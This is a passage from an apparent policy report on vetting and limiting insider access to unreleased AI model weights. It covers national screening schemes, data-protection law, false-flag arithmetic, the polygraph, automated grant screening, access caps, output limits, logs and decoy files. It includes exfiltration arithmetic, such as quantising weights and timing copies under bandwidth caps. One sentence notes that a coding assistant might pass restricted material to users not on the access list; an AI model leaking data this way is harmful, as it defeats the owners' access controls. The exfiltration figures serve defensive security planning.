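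Britain also keeps its refusal figures secret. In April 2026 a minister declined to say how many DV applicants the government had approved or refused the year before (Parallel Parliament, *Cabinet Office*, 2026). The information regulator had already ruled that the Cabinet Office could withhold vetting applications and outcomes (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2025).

The AI Security Institute, which tests companies' unreleased models, adapts its recruitment to this system. According to AISI's *Careers*, it can hire "almost all nationalities" for technical roles and sponsor their visas, while non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Not every role needs vetting. CTC and SC usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and DV at least ten. The institute can therefore hire an engineer who arrived last month, but would normally have to wait two years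 before giving her a job that needs SC. Its adverts have asked for BPSS as a minimum, with a strong preference for people eligible for CTC.

Posts at institutes outside government can also need clearance. Applicants for one research post at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, had to be eligible for Developed Vetting (DV) and state their current nationality and their nationality at birth.

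The employer's job continues after a clearance is granted. *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, UK Security Vetting's guidance for clearance holders, describes vetting as a "snapshot" and gives line managers a part in maintaining confidence afterwards.

### Canada's two lists

Since May 2024, Canada's federal research funders have refused to fund university research that aims to advance a sensitive technology if anyone on the project, whatever their nationality, currently has a post at a listed organisation or receives money or other support from one. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *New Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern* (2023) tells applicants to check their project against a list of technologies, which includes areas of AI, and then their team against a list of organisations.

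Canada's organisations list first came out with 103 entries, 85 in China, 12 in Iran and 6 in Russia, according to University Affairs' *Universities welcome clarity on national security rules*. The official text, the Government of Canada's *Named Research Organizations* (2024), includes aliases, which are worth searching for because a CV may use a university's older name.

Researchers named in the application sign a statement that they have no such ties. Students and other staff who join the project don't sign, but according to the Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, they must comply for as long as the grant lasts. Past ties don't count, so a graduate of a listed university is eligible if she has left and has no duty to return. A social scientist who only uses a language model to sort data needs no statement, but if the project begins to advance AI itself, the team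 must tell the funder and wait for approval.

The statement takes little time to complete. Twice a year, the funders draw a small random sample of grants using only reference numbers, so that nobody's name or origin influences the choice. Public Safety Canada coordinates the checks. A researcher who makes a false statement can lose the grant and the right to apply for others.

Canada hasn't published how many people or projects the policy has stopped. Its *Annual Report on the Implementation of Research Security Policies* for 2023–24 deferred those results to the next edition, and the government's index of these reports still listed no later edition in May 2026.

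Figures are available for an older set of rules on research partnerships, under which funders refer worrying applications to the intelligence agencies. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of the Funding to Build Canada’s Research Security Capacity* found that funders referred 3.2% of applications in a pilot from July 2021 to January 2023. The agencies judged that 68% of those referred, or about 2.2% of all applications, could pose a risk that no safeguard would remove. Global News reported that 36 of 1,743 applications had been refused by November 2023, a similar share.

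Refusals then became rare. At a conference in June 2025, officials said they had rejected only four proposals on national security grounds in the past year, according to UBC's *2025 Research Security Conference Final Report*, which the organisers compiled from handwritten notes. The officials saw fewer high-risk applications and better plans for managing risk. But researchers at the same conference described colleagues who avoid hiring any graduate of a listed organisation, though the policy allows such hires. This excess caution could partly explain the fall in refusals.

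Public Safety Canada found no harm from the partnership rules to the diversity of applicants or funding recipients. That finding does not cover students whom professors quietly decide not to hire.

The policy also doesn't formally consider foreign talent recruitment programs unless they tie the researcher to a listed organisation. It applies only to grants from particular federal funders, so it doesn't cover a model that a university trained entirely with a company's money. An expert panel quoted in Research Money's *Canada’s approach to protecting sensitive research lacks integration and scientific evidence* called the limited control over research without public funding "a gap in the domestic approach".

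Provinces add their own rules. In 2025 Ontario became the first province to put academic research security into law, and its institutions can lose funding if they don't comply. The funders told the UBC conference that they planned to update both federal lists in autumn 2025, so an institute should check the current versions online.

### The Netherlands and the European Union

The Dutch government put a draft Knowledge Security Screening Act out for public consultation in April 2025. It would require a government check for anyone, including Dutch citizens, who wanted access to designated sensitive knowledge at a university or research institute. The government expected roughly 8,000 checks a year, and universities objected to the cost and the likely delays to hiring.

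Under the timetable at that point, the law would take effect in 2027 at the earliest, so a Dutch institute can't base its vetting on it yet. For now, the institute can ask the national contact point for knowledge security about a doubtful case, which gives advice but doesn't clear anyone.

The EU has no common screening scheme for researchers. In May 2024 the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted a recommendation on research security. Under it, governments should support their universities with advice and information, and universities should assess risks before entering international collaborations. The Council favoured measures that don't single out a country, and stressed academic freedom and non-discrimination. The recommendation isn't binding, so a university can't cite it as legal authority for a background check.

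The European Commission has since worked on a European centre of expertise and a shared platform for checking foreign partners. These should help an institute look up an unfamiliar university, but they won't establish whether an applicant is trustworthy. Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund, can exclude organisations from particular calls on security grounds, but these exclusions don't determine whom a laboratory may employ.

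### Japan and South Korea

Japan began clearing people for economic secrets on 16 May 2025, under a law passed a year earlier. The law covers information that the government holds and has designated as important to economic security, such as details of weak points in supply chains or critical infrastructure. Companies and research bodies can receive this information under contract, and their staff then need clearance.

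The Cabinet Office normally investigates, and the ministry that holds the information decides whether to grant clearance. With the person's consent, investigators check their criminal record, finances, alcohol and drug use, mental health, past mishandling of information and links to espionage or terrorism. They also record the nationality of close relatives and household members. A clearance lasts up to ten years, and the employer may not use the result for other purposes. The system would cover an institute's own model weights only if they became designated government information, so it changes nothing for most AI laboratories.

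Japan's export controls are more useful here. Since May 2022 they have covered some transfers of controlled technology between people who both live in Japan. The institute needs a licence if the recipient is under strong foreign influence, for example because of an employment contract with a foreign university or because a quarter or more of their income comes from a foreign government. This applies to Japanese citizens too. Institutes usually ask new staff to declare such ties and require existing staff to report later ones. Like American export controls, the rule applies only to technology on a control list.

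South Korea controls the technology and leaves most checks on people to the organisation that holds it. The industry ministry designates "national core technologies", and an organisation that developed one with state research money needs approval before exporting it. The ministry has 45 days to decide, plus time for any technical review. Holders must restrict access to the technology and manage the people who work with it. The list can grow while a project is under way, and the KAIST lidar case shows why an institute should keep checking it.

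Korea's parliament tightened the law from July 2025. The maximum fine for taking a national core technology abroad rose from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won (about $4.5 million), and prosecutors now have to prove only that the person knew the technology would be used abroad, not that they intended it. The ministry can also tell an organisation to apply for a ruling on whether it holds a core technology. A Korean institute with an unusual model should ask for a ruling before it opens a shared folder to a foreign partner.

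### What European law stops an institute from doing

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept its own version of after leaving the EU, applies to an institute's vetting files. The institute needs a legal basis for each kind of information it collects and may collect only what the purpose requires. Consent is rarely a sound basis, because an applicant who wants the job can't freely refuse. A public institute must usually rely on a legal duty or a public task, and should record which one before it sends out the first questionnaire.

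Vetting that could seriously affect people will often need a written impact assessment. People being vetted can generally ask for a copy of their file. A government agency doing national security work may be exempt from these rules, but a university doesn't gain that exemption by calling its own checks national security work.

Information about ethnicity, political opinions and health gets stronger protection. This affects ethnicity surveys, which an institute might use to test its vetting for bias. British law specifically provides for equality monitoring, but France heavily restricts the collection of ethnic data. A French institute might have to test its screeners with anonymised files instead.

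The EU's Race Equality Directive bans discrimination by racial or ethnic origin but doesn't cover different treatment based on nationality. Free movement law fills part of that gap for EU citizens, so a Dutch university can't prefer Dutch citizens to Bulgarians for an ordinary research post. Governments may still reserve some posts that exercise public authority for their own citizens. Citizens of non-EU countries have weaker protection, which varies with their residence status and with national law.

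Britain's Equality Act 2010 counts nationality as part of race. An institute may refuse to let someone start without an ATAS certificate because the government's rules require one. If the institute also used the list of 38 exempt countries to decide who may read the weights, it would no longer be carrying out a government requirement, and it would probably have to persuade a tribunal that its rule was a proportionate way to protect national security. That would be difficult if asking about contracts and foreign funding would have been enough.

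Criminal record checks are the most restricted of the usual checks. Article 10 of the GDPR allows an employer to handle information about convictions only under the control of an official authority or where national law permits it with safeguards. A private institute therefore can't pay a firm to search court records across Europe and keep the results unless one of these conditions is met. Public funding doesn't necessarily make an institute an official authority.

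National law determines what an employer can ask for. In the Netherlands, the applicant requests a certificate of conduct from a justice ministry agency, which considers whether any offences are relevant to the job. The employer learns only whether the agency issued the certificate. In Britain, an ordinary employer can ask for a basic check, which shows only "unspent" convictions, those the person must still declare by law. It would not show a spent conviction for hacking. Fuller checks are available only for certain kinds of work, such as jobs with children.

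### How the designs compare

| Scheme | Who decides | What triggers a check | What counts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British ATAS | Foreign Office | Research in a listed subject | Nationality, subject, personal record | 98% within 30 working days |
| British clearance | Government vetting agency and departments | The post | Personal record and, in practice, residence | Targets of 25 or 95 days in 2022 |
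| Canadian policy | Funders, relying on researchers' statements | A grant that advances a listed technology | Subject and current affiliation | No wait; sample checks after the award |
| Dutch bill | Government | Access to designated knowledge | Subject and personal record | Not in force |
| Japanese clearance | Ministry holding the information | Access to designated government information | Personal record and foreign links | Varies |
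| South Korean export rule | Industry ministry | Export of a core technology | Subject | 45 days plus technical review |

When the state screens applicants at the border, officials can consult records that an institute's personnel office will never see. But the institute has to wait for the result and learns little from it. An ATAS certificate doesn't show whether the applicant was an easy case or a close call. Screening by nationality also misses a citizen of an exempt country who has a paid post in Harbin.

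A list of organisations is faster and fairer to individuals, because researchers can read it and end ties to a listed organisation before applying. It works best against affiliations that people disclose. A spy has no reason to disclose one, and a recruiter can easily hire through an unlisted company.

Self-assessment can consider details that a list misses, such as a contract that gives another university ownership of a researcher's results. Some German institutions have committees that help researchers recognise sensitive work, according to Research Money. The weakness is that an institute judges projects it wants to go ahead, often with few staff. Delegates at the UBC conference reported that small institutions struggled, and that federal funding for research security had stayed at 25 million Canadian dollars while requirements grew.

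### When someone gets access later

In this example, the invented 400-person institute belongs to a university, and three people gain access to its unreleased weights a year after arriving. The table compares the British certificate with the Canadian policy. In the Canadian case, a federal grant pays for work on the model. The postdoc appears twice because she could gain access in two ways.

| Person | Would ATAS require a new check? | Would the Canadian policy apply? |
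|---|---|---|
| A Chinese postdoc on a Skilled Worker visa moves from translation research to work on the unreleased model | Yes, because her research has changed | Yes. She must have no current tie to a listed organisation |
| The same postdoc keeps her project, but an administrator gives her account permission to copy the weights | No | Only if she also works on the grant |
| A French professor with a paid post at a listed Chinese university joins the model team | No, because France is exempt | Yes. He must give up the post or stay off the project |
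| A contractor takes over the storage system | No | Probably not, since he does no research |

The Foreign Office requires a new ATAS certificate when a researcher's project, employer or job title changes, but not when their file permissions change. ATAS can therefore catch a move between projects if somebody reports it. The Canadian policy comes closer to covering changes in access, because it applies to people who join a funded project later. According to the government's FAQ, grant holders should also set up safeguards so that collaborators with listed ties don't gain access to the funded research. The FAQ doesn't address storage contractors who have no part in the research.

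When someone moves to a post that requires clearance, British vetting can cover the new access because the person must pass before starting. That helps the AI Security Institute more than a university laboratory whose posts have no link to government secrets. The Dutch bill would deal with later access best, since access itself would trigger a check for everyone, but only if the government listed the relevant AI knowledge. In the meantime, an institute in any of these countries would have to set its own rule that administrators ask for a completed check before adding an account to the group that can copy the weights.

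## Screening people before they get access

Before an administrator gives someone permission to copy unreleased model weights, the institute can run up to eight checks. Six cover identity and right to work, qualifications and past jobs, publications and affiliations, funding and outside contracts, presence on restricted entity lists, and finances. The other two are an interview and, in a few cases, a government clearance. Most checks compare a person's own account with a record that somebody else keeps, so they fail when the record is missing, out of date or about a different person.

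### Who the person is

A member of staff checks each person's identity by comparing their face, in person, with the photograph on their original passport or identity card. Employers in most countries must do some version of this to confirm the right to work. The check finds borrowed and stolen identities, like the one that fooled KnowBe4. It does little against a state that issues its own agent a genuine passport, because it only confirms that the person matches the document.

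Name discrepancies can cause problems for honest people during screening. Chinese, Arabic and Russian names can be spelled several ways in Latin letters, and some researchers publish under a name that appears on none of their documents. The institute should ask for every name and spelling a person has used, including the original script, because later searches depend on them.

The personnel office checks qualifications and jobs by writing to the universities and employers on the CV, using contact details it has found itself. China, Britain and the United States all have online services that confirm degrees. These checks catch invented degrees and, less often, hidden dismissals. Many employers confirm only dates and a job title, because a frank reference can lead to a lawsuit. A dishonest applicant can also leave a bad year off the CV or list a friend's company that will vouch for anything.

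Universities merge, and some registrars never answer letters from abroad, so a missing reply isn't evidence that an applicant lied about a degree. The institute can accept other evidence, such as a thesis in a national library.

### Ties to other institutions

A person's published papers show where they have worked, with whom, and often who funded the work, because journals print authors' affiliations and funding acknowledgements. Anyone may read these records, though European data protection law governs what an institute keeps. A librarian could search one person's papers in an hour or two, with some help from a colleague who reads the relevant language.

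Publication searches can miss a post that a researcher leaves off her papers, but false matches are more common. Thousands of scientists share names such as Wei Zhang, and the address on a 2026 paper may be where the author worked in 2024. Toby Smith, of the Association of American Universities, told C4ISRNET (2026) that China Initiative investigators mistook co-authorship for direct contact or shared data, and old ties for current ones. Under American funders' rules, a joint paper with someone in China is not enough to refuse a grant.

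For private contracts, the institute and its funders depend almost entirely on what people disclose. *Research Security*, an October 2026 audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) generally checks disclosures against additional outside sources only after an allegation, and doesn't require researchers to list all their past affiliations. From 2017 through 2025, NIH received 697 allegations of foreign interference and found disclosure violations in 264 cases (38%).

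An institute can ask a broader question than most funders do, such as "Which organisations have paid you, given you a title, hosted you or received work from you in the past five years?" This picks up honorary posts that an honest person might leave off a form about employment. It won't make a dishonest person disclose a secret contract, but they can't later claim that nobody asked.

Anyone can quickly check the answers against restricted entity lists. The Commerce Department has a free tool that searches several American lists at once, but the Pentagon's list of universities needs a separate search. Fortune (2026) reports that the version released in July 2026 names 130 institutions, the vast majority of them Chinese.

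A recruiter can avoid screening lists by paying through an unlisted company. The US government also has trouble identifying foreign entities. GAO's *Research Security* (2024) reports that it was hard to determine whether federal research money had reached a foreign entity of concern, and that agencies wanted more guidance on how to decide whether an organisation was foreign.

Honest mistakes in screening against lists mostly come from similar names. The Commerce Department put Beijing Institute of Technology (北京理工大学) on its Entity List in 2020. Anming Hu, the Tennessee professor whom a judge acquitted, had taught at a different university, Beijing University of Technology (北京工业大学). Screeners should compare the Chinese names before treating a match as real.

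### Money, interviews and clearances

Employers check credit reports for debts and missed payments on the theory that people in financial trouble are easier to bribe. An institute in the United States needs the person's written permission to get a report, and some states restrict employers' use of credit history. Credit reports are a poor guide to risk among researchers. Most doctoral students look vulnerable because they have large loans and no savings, and someone who has just arrived from abroad has no local credit file.

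Credit reports also miss most of the relevant information. An American credit report would not have shown Charles Lieber's bank account in China. Asking about shares and directorships and then searching business registers is more useful, and might have revealed the company that Li Chen and Yu Zhou founded in China while they worked at the Ohio hospital. Institutes have to specify who must answer these questions. GAO reported in January 2026 that some agencies funding small firms had not clarified which individuals must disclose foreign investments.

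The interviewer has the CV and any contracts at hand and asks every candidate the same questions about gaps in the CV, who will own the results of outside work, and whether anyone has put pressure on the candidate or their family. The interview is a good way to clear up contradictions, and it gives a person under threat a chance to say so.

Interviewers are bad at spotting liars. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled more than 200 sets of experiments and found that people correctly told lies from truth 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. An honest postdoc answering in her third language may seem more nervous than a practised liar. Interviewers should therefore write down facts to verify and leave out impressions of sincerity.

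A government clearance draws on police and intelligence records that no institute can see. Most institutes can't request a clearance, but one from an earlier job is useful evidence if the institute can find out its level and date. Clearance investigators can miss someone no agency has a record of. They can also take a long time to check an honest person who has lived in several countries, so a long wait isn't a sign of guilt.

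### Visitors

Visitors often get the lightest checks because they stay only briefly. An analysis published on 13 October 2026 by Digital Science, a research technology company, makes this look unwise. It covers more than 3 million publications from 2016 to 2025 that acknowledged American federal funding, by about 1.9 million researchers who gave American affiliations. Xueying Han, who wrote the analysis, compared the researchers' affiliations with restricted entity lists from the United States and allied governments. Of the researchers linked to both a restricted entity and an American institution, 14,549 (48.2%) held the American affiliation for 24 months or less.

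Disclosure rules can miss visiting scholars because their affiliation of record during the stay is usually the host institution. For example, a scholar who arrives from a listed university in Harbin is recorded as a member of the host laboratory in Ohio. If the forms ask only about current posts, the scholar does not have to disclose the one in Harbin.

The 48.2% figure is hard to interpret because the company's announcement gives no comparable figure for researchers without a restricted tie. Short stays are normal for postdocs everywhere, so visitors from listed universities may leave no sooner than anyone else. A study of publications also misses visitors who published nothing, and it may understate how long someone stayed if they published only at the start. A link to a listed university doesn't mean that anyone took anything. The company sells Dimensions, the database behind the study,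 as a tool for research security screening, so it benefits if institutions decide to screen more people.

The same analysis found that the overall problem is small and shrinking. Only 2% of researchers had both an American and a restricted affiliation in the same year, and the share of federally supported papers with a restricted affiliation fell by 30% between 2018 and 2025.

Han recommends screening all researchers consistently, matching the scrutiny to how sensitive the work is, and sometimes imposing a cooling-off period that keeps people who have recently left a restricted entity off sensitive projects. For visitors, a cooling-off period can easily amount to a refusal, since a 12-month period would take up the whole of a 12-month visit. It would be more honest to offer the visitor a project that doesn't involve model weights.

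A light check on a visitor can miss a false identity. In October 2022 Norway's security police arrested a guest researcher at the university in Tromsø who had a Brazilian identity and degrees from Canadian universities. He later admitted that he was a Russian named Mikhail Mikushin, and Norway handed him over in the prisoner exchange of August 2024. Checking his qualifications would not have exposed him, because his degrees were real. The university had little chance of detecting an identity he had spent years building, but it could still control what a guest could access.

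Most of the 60 visitors at the invented institute need only query access. For them, it is probably enough to check their identity in person, ask what positions they have held in the past five years, and give them an account with an end date. A visitor who needs to copy the weights should go through the same checks as an employee who does, even for a three-week stay.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose an institute has 400 insiders, one of whom is an offender, and screens them all with a check that catches 80% of offenders and wrongly flags 5% of honest people. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI institutes.

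The check will on average flag 0.8 offenders and about 20 honest people (5% of 399), so about one flag in 26 is right. In general, the chance that a flag is right is *sp* ÷ (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the base rate (the share of real offenders among the people screened), *s* is the share of offenders the check catches, and *f* is the share of honest people it wrongly flags. With a base rate of 1 in 400, the result depends mostly on *f*. For half the flags to be right, the check could wrongly flag only about one honest person in 500.

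A false flag rate of 5% is roughly in line with what agencies produce. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* reported in November 2026 that five agencies reviewed more than 28,000 proposals from small businesses in fiscal 2024 and 2025 and identified over 1,700 possible foreign risks, or about six per hundred proposals. Some of those risks were real ties, such as a researcher who was then a professor in China, so they weren't all false flags, but following them up takes a lot of work.

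| Method at the invented institute | Offenders flagged | Honest people flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check, on all 400 | 0.8 | 20 | 1 in 26 |
| Nationality, which flags 120 | 0 or 1 | 119 or 120 | 1 in 120 at best |
| The check, on the 12 who can copy the weights | 0.02 | 0.6 | 1 in 26 |

Flagging by nationality does worse even if the guess about the offender's country is correct. If the guess is wrong, the institute investigates 120 innocent people and misses the offender. Before anyone knows where the offender comes from, the odds are worse than those in the table. If people of the flagged nationality are no more likely than others to offend, a flag is right one time in 400, which is no better than picking someone at random. If they are three times as likely to offend, a flag is right about one time in 213.

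Once an agency has a specific allegation, knowing which country is involved seems to help little in predicting whether the case will end in a violation. GAO's *Research Security* (2026) analysed NIH's cases from 2017 to 2024 and found that those involving China were no more or less likely to end in a violation than those involving other countries. The proportion of serious violations also did not differ significantly between racial groups. However, Asian researchers faced more of the allegations, and the analysis can't show how many researchers with similar ties were never reported.

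Screening only the 12 people who can copy the weights reduces the average number of false flags from 20 to 0.6, but it doesn't make each flag more accurate. If the offender is equally likely to be any of the 400 people, there is only a 3% chance that they are among the 12, so the chance that a flagged person is the offender stays at one in 26. With so few false flags, the institute can read the contract, call the former employer and hear the person's explanation. With 20, a small personnel office will be tempted to refuse people because of a flag alone. The other 388 people go unscreened, which is tolerable only because they have no ordinary way to copy the weights.

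A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If the institute puts the 21 or so flagged people through another check with the same error rates, an average of about 0.64 offenders and one honest person will remain flagged, so about two in five of those flags will be correct. However, the chance of catching the offender falls from 80% to 64%. These figures are also optimistic, because someone who has prepared well enough to fool one check has probably prepared for the next.

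### The polygraph

For decades, American agencies have relied on the polygraph to screen for spies. It records physical responses such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions. Congress restricted lie detectors in most private workplaces in 1988. Before then, 400,000 workers a year suffered at work after wrongly failing a test, according to one estimate from Senate testimony cited in *Lie Detector Roulette* (Mother Jones, 2002). The 1988 law exempts government agencies, so some public institutes could legally use lie detectors.

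The strongest evidence against polygraph screening is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which a committee of scientists wrote after a dispute over testing at the Energy Department's laboratories. The committee calculated what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, assuming an accuracy index of 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

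| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive enough to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Strict enough to avoid most false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 |

At the sensitive setting, about one in 200 people who fail the test is a spy. At the strict setting, the figure is about one in 20, but most spies pass. No setting catches most spies without also failing many honest people. At the invented institute, the sensitive setting would fail about 64 of the 399 honest people.

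Those figures make the polygraph look more accurate than it is likely to be in screening. The National Research Council found a median accuracy index of 0.86 in laboratory data, but its committee thought accuracy in real screening was almost certainly lower than in tests about a specific incident. Nearly all the research concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, in which the liar knows exactly what they are lying about. A screening question, such as whether someone has ever revealed secrets, is vaguer, and an honest person may worry about the answer. Only four of the 57 studies the committee found good enough to use imitated screening. The committee also warned that people might be able to beat the test with training, which spies have the strongest reason to seek.

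The committee found some evidence that truthful people can show the same physical responses as liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe them guilty. This matters for profiling because a truthful Chinese-born researcher who knows that the examiner suspects her might fail for that reason.

Supporters of the polygraph point out that it gets people to confess and deters others from applying. The committee accepted that the polygraph probably has some use of this kind, because people believe in it rather than because it is accurate. The committee advised agencies to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee.

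William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed the later research in 2019 and concluded that its quality had changed little and that the main conclusions of 2003 still stood. The Energy Department cut its screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Screening fewer people reduces the number of false alarms, just as screening 12 people instead of 400 does. An institute without nuclear secrets has no good reason to buy a polygraph.

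### Software that vets grant applicants

Funding agencies now want to automate much of the checking. A May 2025 report by the Pentagon's inspector general found that two overseers were too few to vet more than 27,000 academic research awards. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its AI office to identify tools for "automated vetting and continuous monitoring" and to create a common database of research grants. The House Select Committee on China presented the new measures as a response to its own investigations (*ICYMI*, 2026).

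Screening software typically collects a researcher's papers, affiliations and disclosed funding, matches the names against lists, which it does well, and passes any matches to a person. Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst who argues for tighter research security, told C4ISRNET that AI should do labour-intensive jobs such as comparing the organisations on a disclosure form with a blacklist. David Cattler, who ran the agency that handles most American clearances, thinks AI can also help analysts find the important cases among many duplicate alerts.

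The software can only check forms that have been collected, and about 80% of the Air Force funding transactions sampled by the inspector general lacked documents that can reveal problematic relationships. The Department of War, the Pentagon's new name, must verify every year that the people named in progress reports aren't in malign talent programmes. The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told the inspector general's team that they had not done so.

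In September 2025 the House Select Committee published a report, prepared partly with AI, alleging that the Pentagon had funded 1,400 papers involving partnerships with the Chinese government. University representatives found mistakes in it. The report named a state-backed laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of a collection of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one essay, which had no American authors or federal funding. The report also counted a transistor paper by an author with ties to China's military as Pentagon-funded because the paper referred to other work that the American military had paid for.

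Both mistakes come from treating a connection in a text as a connection between people. AI models have improved a lot since that report, and a newer model would probably interpret the transistor paper correctly. But a better model won't help if the database has merged two researchers with the same name, or if the contract is filed in Chongqing and the model has no access to it.

The Pentagon says its tools assist human reviewers, but it won't disclose its criteria or how it weights them. Outsiders therefore can't estimate how often the tools are wrong. Even a good tool that flagged 5% of 27,000 awards would leave two reviewers with 1,350 cases between them.

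The Transportation Department is doing something similar. It was applying AI to grant reviews by July, according to Smith's *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI* (2026). In October, Graham reported in *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants* (2026) that the department was using AI to deepen its background checks on people and organisations and to look for links to foreign adversaries.

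An institute that uses such a tool should have it show the dated record behind each flag, and should let the person concerned see that record. Whoever runs the tool should not make the decision. The National Science Foundation is testing a roughly similar process, in which its research security staff flag a concern and ask the researcher's institution for more information. A separate team of five or six people from across the agency then decides whether the project needs safeguards. A small institute could do this with two people, provided the second hasn't seen the first one's conclusion.

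### Insiders who passed

Many of the insiders who did the most damage had earned their clearances honestly. Even a perfect check at hiring would have let in Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen. Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, and he then passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and started spying three years later.

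The National Research Council committee raised the same problem with testing job applicants. The examiner asks about past conduct, such as drug use, but has to infer something different, such as whether the applicant will one day spy.

Ana Montes is an exception because Cuban intelligence had recruited her before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. The agency's screening had a chance to detect this, but the agency cleared her. She passed a polygraph in 1994 and kept spying until her arrest in 2001.

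## Limiting and monitoring access after hiring

Only measures that apply after hiring could have stopped Ames and Hanssen. For an institute that holds model weights, the most useful of these is to let only a few people copy the weights. Vetting helps only if it identifies the right person, whereas this limit stops a planted agent, a disgruntled engineer or a thief using a student's stolen password, provided the account they use can't read the file.

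At security level 3, the realistic target for a public institute, RAND (2024) sets a separate cap for each kind of access to the weights. Up to 100 people may run their own code on them through a channel that limits output, up to 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may copy them. RAND had leading AI companies in mind, and its experts disagreed about the numbers. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The hypothetical 400-person institute, with 12 people on its access list, would satisfy both groups.

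A named access list records who may do what, who approved it and when the permission ends. At level 3 nobody has permanent access, so a permission lapses unless someone renews it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also want someone to compare the list regularly with the system settings, since an administrator can change one and forget the other. AI assistants need checking too, because a coding assistant that can read every project may pass restricted material to a user who isn't on the list.

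### Using a model without copying it

For researchers who need only a model's answers, an institute can run the model on a guarded server that accepts text and returns text. RAND also describes a way to retrain a model through a narrow interface, where researchers send in data and corrections but never read the file containing the model's weights. Such interfaces are easy to get wrong. For example, if one includes a function that returns a single weight, a user could copy the whole model by calling that function billions of times.

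A second design lets researchers run any code but limits how much data can leave the server. RAND gives the example of a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, shared by all users. At that rate, a 140-gigabyte model would take 40 years to copy, compared with 19 minutes over an ordinary one-gigabit connection. A thief could first shrink the model to 35 gigabytes by rounding each weight to four bits, which would cut the time to ten years.

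RAND's figures assume models of a terabyte or more, so an institute should do this sum before adopting them. RAND also suggests a personal allowance of one gigabyte a month. Twelve people pooling that allowance could remove the rounded-down model in about three months. To keep the total below 1% of the model a year, RAND's own yardstick, the institute would have to set the shared limit at about 40 kilobytes an hour. That is about 6,500 words of plain text, which is enough for test scores but far too little for anyone who needs to export large files of measurements. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether output limits can work at all without wrecking legitimate research.

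Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, is the hardest case. According to RAND, popular software for this work gives users full access to the weights. These researchers may need the third design, a room with an isolated computer where they can do anything except bring in or take out electronic devices. RUSI, a British defence think tank, warns in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* against letting security block safety-critical evaluation. An institute that exists partly to study dangerous models should have the room ready before it removes access to the software.

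### Approval, logs and departures

Some people must still be able to copy the weights, for example to move them to a new cluster. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy. The value of a second approver depends on how often that person refuses improper requests. At the invented institute, a second approver who refused all of them would cut the 1.2% yearly risk from 12 account holders to almost zero, leaving only the chance that two people conspire. If the approver approved half of them without checking, the risk would fall only to 0.6%.

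Logs record who accessed the weights, and they should be stored where those people can't edit them. At level 3, RAND adds software that looks for unusual transfers and a person who reads a sample of the records. But a weekly review will find a 19-minute theft several days too late to stop it. Logs mainly help to catch repeated theft, like Linwei Ding's 11 months of uploads, and to establish afterwards what happened. To prevent the first copy, an institute needs an output limit or an automatic block.

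Alarms also become less effective as analysts add exceptions to them. If nightly backups set off an alarm, an analyst may exempt the backup account, and the alarm will then miss a thief who gets into that account. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) found that such exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules.

An institute can also plant decoy files, such as one called "final_weights_unreleased" in a forgotten folder. Nobody has a work reason to open such a file, so anyone who does should be asked why. But honest people may open one out of curiosity or by mistake. If the institute waits until someone opens a second decoy before acting, it will spare some innocent people but miss some thieves. It could plant more decoys to catch those thieves, but this would also give honest people more chances to open two. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models this choice mathematically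 and finds that waiting for a second decoy does not always reduce false accusations when both rules must catch the same share of offenders.

When someone leaves, the institute should close every account, collect devices, get confirmation that no files remain in personal accounts, and remind the person of any confidentiality agreement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put this at level 2, so it is basic practice. Changes of role are easier to miss. When a postdoc moves to another project within the institute, nothing prompts the personnel office to tell the system administrator. Setting an end date on every permission solves most of this problem because access expires automatically.

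### RAND's personnel measures

RAND's two reports list separate personnel measures, one set for protecting model weights and the other for protecting know-how. Each level in these lists includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Weights (2024) | Know-how (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Security training on joining | No additions |
| 2 | Regular training, fake phishing emails, monitoring software on devices that join the network | Exit procedures, training on how outsiders seek secrets, protection for whistleblowers |
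| 3 | Insider-threat programme, a way to report risks, telling staff that use of the weights is monitored | Screening of new hires in relevant roles, random spot checks, software that learns each user's normal behaviour |
| 4 | Stronger insider-threat programme, occasional integrity tests | Travel approval, reporting of relationships, compulsory leave and job rotation, publication review, searches on leaving secure rooms, surveillance of movements and communications |
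| 5 | Personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material | Government-cleared staff or an equivalent, no remote work |

A university could adopt most of the measures up to level 3 for a small group without changing the university's character. But level 4 surveillance combines building-entry logs, trips to risky places, unusual meetings and the content of messages. Few academics would accept this, and some countries' laws would forbid it.

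Compulsory leave, a level 4 measure, deserves to be introduced earlier. If an administrator has to take two consecutive weeks off while a colleague does the job, the colleague may notice an odd account or a transfer that nobody can explain. The leave requires no inquiry into anyone's private life, and it shows whether the institute can cope without that administrator.

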